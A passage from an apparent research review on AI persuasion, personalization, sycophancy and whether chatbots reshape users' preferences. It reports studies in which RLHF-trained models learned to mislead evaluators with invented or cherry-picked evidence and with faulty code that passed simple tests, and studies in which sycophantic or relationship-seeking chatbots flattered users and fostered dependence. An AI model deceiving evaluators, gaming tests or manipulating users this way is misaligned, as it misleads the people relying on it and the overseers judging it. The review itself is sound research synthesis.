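| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 messages using up to nine personal attributes | No better on average than a good generic message |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 debated people with access to their demographic data | Beat human opponents in about two-thirds of trials |
| Matz and colleagues | ChatGPT messages matched to psychological profiles | Generally more persuasive, by an amount that depended on the trait and subject |
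| Simchon and colleagues | Political adverts matched to personality | Small gains in how persuasive people thought the adverts were |

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the first, third and fourth of these. The debate experiment comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports the two-thirds figure, which compares GPT-4 with people and so does not show how much the demographic data added.

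Matching messages to personality seems to help, perhaps because psychological information is more useful than demographic information. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another review, calls this explanation premature because the experiments differ in many other ways, including what they measured. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match how much it persuades them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Adverts matched to readers' personalities may therefore please them without changing their minds.

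Tailoring also adds little because the best message for one person is often the best for nearly everyone. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that targeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message for the whole population. If a clear account of the sugar content puts most people off a cereal, working out who would prefer to hear about the price adds little.

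### What months of conversation might add

A profile of nine facts is a poor substitute for a year of someone's conversations. The selection formula for adverts shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can choose among $k$ messages that work equally well on average. One person's response to a message departs from that average by a typical amount $\sigma$, and the model's prediction of this departure has a correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Choosing the message with the best prediction then gains

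$$m_k\,\sigma\,\rho$$

where $m_k$ is 1.27 for six messages, as before. With invented values of 2 points for $\sigma$ and 0.2 for $\rho$, the gain is 0.5 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If a long history raised $\rho$ to 0.6, the gain would be 1.5 points. Perfect knowledge would yield only 2.5. A long history therefore matters a great deal only if people differ widely in what persuades them, and Coppock and colleagues found little sign of that across party lines.

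The formula covers only the choice of message. Over several months, a chatbot could also learn when a person is tired, which claims she usually checks and whose opinion she respects. She might also come to trust it more. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model that targeted a vulnerable 2 per cent of users had learned whose harmful wishes to approve rather than how to change anyone's mind.

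The most relevant test of memory is *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a control version had no personal information.

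Participants noticed the tailoring, but it changed little. They felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, but the control group did so just as fast. On the last day, the chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the tailored versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this analysis was exploratory and was not corrected for the many outcomes the researchers examined.

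After the first conversation, people who had used the tailored versions were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people who had used the untailored one. The memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so the cause may have been its instructions about how to personalize rather than the personal information. The questionnaire group largely caught up over the week.

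Akbulut and colleagues found no sign that tailoring becomes powerful within a week. If anything grew, it was the effect of repeated contact, which doesn't depend on stored information about the user. But they did not ask the chatbot to change anyone's views, and five days is much shorter than the period of use that worries people.

A chatbot that adapts to someone may also move toward her opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the gap between people's opinions and those expressed by a personalized chatbot shrank by more than half during their conversations. Nearly all of this shift came from the chatbot, and the change in people's opinions was too small to distinguish from chance.

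So it is still a conjecture that months of history would make tailoring much more persuasive, and researchers have barely begun to test it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, and most of the others tested a single message on a single occasion. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides better material for such tests, with a dataset that links persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults, held in four waves, to psychological profiles.

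### How long the effect lasts

The effect of a persuasive conversation fades over months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A donation experiment with a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months later, found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

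The effects of conversation do not seem to last longer than those of video. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. On a five-point scale, the chatbot shifted people's views by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, slightly more than half their original size.

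As with repeated adverts, the effect that remains after one conversation could build up over many. If a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of that survives for a month, monthly conversations would eventually leave them about 17 points from their starting view just after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first and that nobody argues the other side in between. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

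### Comparing a conversation with an advert

Unlike television viewers, the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, were paid for their time and often spent ten minutes on one subject. The gap between a 10-point effect from a chatbot and the tiny effects of campaign advertising therefore does not show that chatbots are far more powerful.

How far a message moves opinion also depends on its subject. With no AI involved, the teacher's video moved opinion on immigrants' access to college support about seven times as far as the presidential adverts in Coppock and colleagues' experiments moved opinion of a candidate. Most voters already have firm views on a presidential candidate but may never have thought about college fees for immigrants. A fair comparison would therefore test a chatbot and an advert on the same issue, in the same kind of survey.

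In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, an older chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models did better in 2026. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the share of people who supported lower college fees for immigrants rose by 20.3 percentage points after a chat and by 13.5 after a short video.

Accounting for time changes the comparison. The typical participant in that experiment read 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68, which probably takes at least three minutes. The table uses that estimate and assumes a 200-word message takes about a minute to read.

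| Comparison | Conversation | Advert or message |
|---|---|---|
| Points per exposure, US immigration policy, 2026 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Points per minute, same experiment | At most 7 | 14 to 27 |
| Points per exposure, GPT-4o on UK policy, 2025 | About 10 | About 7 |
| Points per minute, same experiment | About 1 | About 7 |
| Lasting points per person reached, US, 2025 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.7 |

The first minute of an argument probably persuades more than the ninth, so these rates favour short formats. Nine adverts in a row would not persuade anyone nine times as much as one. Still, the rates show that much of a conversation's advantage over an advert comes from taking more of a person's time.

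The last row comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for political chats through adverts on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 users who saw an offer of $1 for talking to a chatbot, 73 wrote at least two messages. If each of those 73 moved by a lasting 5 points, as in the survey, the average over everyone who saw the offer would be 0.04 points. People don't have to agree to a chat to see a video advert. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's survey effect would survive on YouTube. The lowest answer was 1 per cent and the median was 14 per cent, which gives the range of 0.05 to 0.7 points.

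Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for adverts. For the adverts, they used the experts' lowest answer and assumed that 99 per cent of the effect would be lost outside the survey. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect, though nobody has measured that loss. With the experts' median answer, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

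Getting people to talk to a chatbot is mainly a problem for campaigns that have to recruit them. Hundreds of millions of people already use a chatbot every week for their own reasons, and some ask it about politics or what to eat. A developer that instructed such a chatbot to take sides would pay nothing to reach them and would not need to train it on their reactions first.

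## Whether people's standards change or only their ratings

Persuasion experiments measure what people think of a policy or a charity, whereas preference manufacturing concerns what they think of the optimizer's own output. A higher rating of that output can have several causes. Suppose the woman who wants to eat better rated her chatbot's advice 7 out of 10 last spring and rates it 8 now. The advice may have improved, the chatbot may have become better at hiding its mistakes, or a year of use may have changed what she likes in an answer.

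### Better answers, fooled judges and changed judges

| Test | If the answers improved | If the chatbot fooled her | If her standards changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the answers against the facts | More are right | No more are right | No more need be right |
| Show old and new answers to people who have never used the chatbot | They prefer the new ones | They prefer the new ones | They see no improvement |
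| Ask her to rate last spring's answers again | Much the same scores | Much the same scores | Different scores |
| Ask her again after months without the chatbot | She still prefers the new ones | She still does, unless someone has pointed out the mistakes | She still does if the change has lasted |

Fresh raters and old answers work best in combination. Let $O$ and $N$ be the average ratings of old and new answers, with $u$ for long-term users and $f$ for fresh raters. The part of the users' increase that comes from a change in the users is

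$$(N_u - O_u) - (N_f - O_f)$$

Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that fresh raters give the old answers 60 and the new ones 66, while long-term users give them 54 and 72. Users then prefer the new answers by 18 points and fresh raters by 6, so 12 of the 18 points come from a change in the users. Fact-checking can show whether the other 6 reflect better advice or better-hidden mistakes. If users had only become more generous, both of their scores would rise equally and the gap would still be 6 points. But the comparison requires assigning people to long-term use at random, because people who already like cheerful answers will use a cheerful chatbot more.

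People also reverse their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply only 68 per cent of the time. When they had first called one reply much better, they still preferred it only 74 per cent of the time. If such reversals go equally in both directions, a study needs about 2,000 repeated comparisons in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point shift in taste.

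### Wrong answers that looked right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

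RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of its answers before training and 65 per cent after it, when the reward model was built for the task. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The trained question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to use.

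The evaluators did not know which version produced each output, and nobody saw the same question twice. A change in their taste therefore can't explain the results, but flaws in the training might.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original paper's code and found that it cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. A model trained this way can do little more than guess and argue well. In the programming task, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

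The critics reran one version of the question-answering experiment with a newer model, complete stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correct answers. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain reward at the expense of correct answers. So the missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the original result may also have depended on the older model. Wen's team told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information.

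Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on approval can reward deception, and Carroll had himself worked on the experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings. The evidence that these particular models misled people is therefore still valid, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF with paid raters produces such models.

### One conversation about a quarrel

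Advice about a quarrel with a flatmate is harder to check than a computer program because there is no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then tested how such endorsement affects the person who receives it.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the AI that agreed with people and the one that disagreed, in points on a seven-point scale.

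| What people rated | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the disagreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of condemnation rather than their liking for flattery. In the 2026 version, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

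Participants called the agreeable AI objective or fair about as often as they did the disagreeable one, which suggests that many were fooled into taking flattery for an impartial opinion. Each person judged the AI only once, so the experiments can't show whether it created a new taste for agreement. Most people probably liked agreement already. But if people do come back to the agreeable AI more often, the optimizer and evaluator become more tightly coupled.

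### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a milder comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that set out several views without taking sides, a challenging one or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier sessions.

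People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. The gap was 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

Friends and family serve much the same purpose here as last spring's answers do in the test of a changed judge. The researchers changed only the chatbot, yet people's ratings of their friends and family differed. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change the standard by which people judge its alternatives. But the effect is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Another possible explanation is that some friendships really got worse, since people with the sycophantic chatbot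 were more inclined to act on its advice, and many of the conversations were about actions that may have been unwise.

The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, with little sign of further growth. But participants' feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks, somewhat faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them or was easy to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Participants had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each chatbot, so most of them probably already had this preference before the experiment.

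### Choosing a chatbot over a person

Experience with a chatbot can also affect whom people want to talk to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to one regardless of their answer. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Preferences shifted toward AI even among people who had first asked for a human.

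Much of this may be ordinary learning. People came away believing the AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, and someone who learns that a café is good can start going there without changing what she wants from coffee. Also, the alternative to the AI was a stranger rather than a friend.

Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human.

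| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics shows that a month of using ChatGPT was not enough by itself to change these answers. The groups started from different levels, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for this. The analysis leaves out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they missed sessions or surveys, and people who keep talking to a chatbot every day for a month may be easier to win over. The researchers also did not record whom participants actually turned to afterwards.

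### Liking less and wanting more

Ratings and return visits can move in opposite directions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguished liking an AI from wanting it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have experiences of their own.

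In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

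The results for wanting were different. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder each week when the conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also reported intentions to seek AI companionship in future that were about 6 points stronger. A single conversation had no detectable effect on those intentions a month later. Yet the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

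When Kirk and colleagues classified people by their individual trends, 23 per cent wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, but that estimate rests on a one-sided test and a somewhat noisy classification. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so the increase may partly reflect the end of a daily routine. Another reason for caution is that word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion in a smaller, 21-day experiment with 183 people (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026).

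The results of the month-long trial complicate the argument about returning judges. If a developer trained a chatbot on newcomers' ratings of how engaging it is, warmth would have an 11-point advantage, but with ratings from people in their twentieth session, the advantage would be only 4 points. If the developer trained on return visits instead, repeated exposure might strengthen the reward for warmth, provided that people act on their stated intentions.

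### The same raters two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was further trained on the original participants' pooled ratings, one also learned from each person's own ratings, one received a written profile of the user, and one was a standard Llama model.

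People preferred both of the versions trained on the old ratings. After two years of rapid growth in AI use, those ratings were therefore still some guide to what the same people liked, which counts against a wholesale change in taste. But the test is not very sensitive. Training on the ratings made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, and people might reward these widely liked traits just as much even if their standards had changed. Participants also judged new conversations rather than the replies they had originally rated, so the comparison does not reveal smaller changes in individual taste.

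### Reading tastes from clicks

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, have much longer records of behaviour than most chatbot studies. Turning these records into preferences requires assumptions about how people choose. Suppose a woman picks a cooking video over a news video 73 per cent of the time in January and 88 per cent in June. A simple choice model is

$$P(\text{cooking}) = \sigma(k\,g)$$

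where $g$ is how much more she likes cooking videos and $k$ is how strongly her liking determines her clicks. The product $kg$ has risen from 1 to 2. Her taste for cooking may have doubled, or her taste may be the same and she may simply click less at random. These clicks fit both explanations equally well.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before a platform adopts it. The method learns how preferences develop and compares the predicted change with a "safe" one, for example by measuring how well the recommendations would suit the user's original tastes. Developers can then penalize a recommender during training for changing preferences too much. In tests with simulated users, recommenders trained with the penalty produced changes closer to the safe ones, and the estimates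 agreed well with the simulation's true values.

With real people, there are no true values to compare the estimates against. The paper acknowledges this, and that the method needs a designed model of how users choose. Correct predictions of behaviour would make the estimates more credible, but a model can predict clicks well and still mistake $k$ for $g$.

Using language models to simulate users doesn't remove the difficulty. PRISM-X repeated its whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as people did, but they predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own repeated answers did. They also discussed different topics and reacted differently as a conversation went on. A simulation may therefore identify the more popular chatbot but poorly represent how a particular person's taste develops.

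### Cereal in a plain bowl

Sales figures have the same ambiguity as ratings. If a shopper switches from one sweet cereal to another after an advert, her choice of brand has changed, but her taste for sugar may not have. The television estimates by Shapiro and colleagues measure how much more of a brand people buy, which could reflect a change in taste or only in choice of brand.

A blind tasting could separate changes in taste from changes in brand choice. Researchers could serve sweet and plain flakes in unmarked bowls to similar families on either side of a border between television markets, where one side had seen many more adverts for sweet cereal. If the adverts had changed taste, families on that side would rate the sweet flakes higher even without seeing the box. If the adverts had changed only brand choice, the difference would appear only when people could see the packaging. Total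 cereal sales would also help, since they stay the same when brands only take customers from each other. Like the sales estimates, the tasting would miss tastes that advertising had spread on both sides of the border.

In politics, the equivalent question is whether people choose a party for its positions or adopt positions because their party holds them. Suppose half of a party's 100 supporters favour free school meals in January. The party adopts the policy in March, and by June 70 per cent of its supporters favour it. This could happen if 20 of the 50 opponents changed their minds. It could also happen if nobody changed their mind but 29 opponents left the party, because 50 of the remaining 71 supporters is also about 70 per cent. Researchers could tell these cases apart by interviewing the same people before and after the party adopted the policy, but not from two separate polls.

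Even a supporter who changed her answer may only have been repeating the party's line. Still wanting free school meals after the party dropped them would be better evidence that her preference had changed. Stubager's largely negative result on council-house sales covered attitudes as well as votes.

### When changed judges train the next model

Preference manufacturing would feed on itself if a chatbot changed people, their new judgments retrained it, and the retrained chatbot changed them further. A simple model shows when that would happen. Let $w_n$ be how warm the chatbot is in round $n$, and $s_n$ how far users' standards have shifted towards rewarding warmth:

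$$s_n = a\,w_n, \qquad w_{n+1} = w_0 + b\,s_n$$

Here $a$ is how strongly warmth changes people, $b$ is how strongly training responds to the change, and $w_0$ is how warm the chatbot would be if its judges never changed. If $ab$ lies between −1 and 1, warmth settles at

$$w = \frac{w_0}{1-ab}$$

With $ab = 0.1$, the loop adds only 11 per cent to the original warmth. With $ab = 0.5$, it doubles the warmth, and if $ab$ is 1 or more, the warmth keeps growing. But $a$ can also be negative. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew less impressed by warmth as they got used to it. If training relied on their ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, the loop would counteract increases in warmth, and $ab = -0.5$ would leave the chatbot a third less warm than if the judges had not changed. If training relied on their desire to come back instead, $a$ could be positive.

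Each available study covers part of this cycle. The month-long trials measured changes in people but did not train a new model on their later judgments. PRISM-X trained models on people's ratings and brought the same people back, but those people had not been using the models in the meantime. Hahm and colleagues collected new labels and retrained for five rounds, but they used an AI judge whose standards could not change. Meta repeatedly updated its AI characters with data from live conversations, but it reported how much people used the characters, not whether users' standards had shifted. None of these studies estimated both $a$ and $b$ for the same people and the same model, so the claim that the effect grows from round to round is still a prediction.
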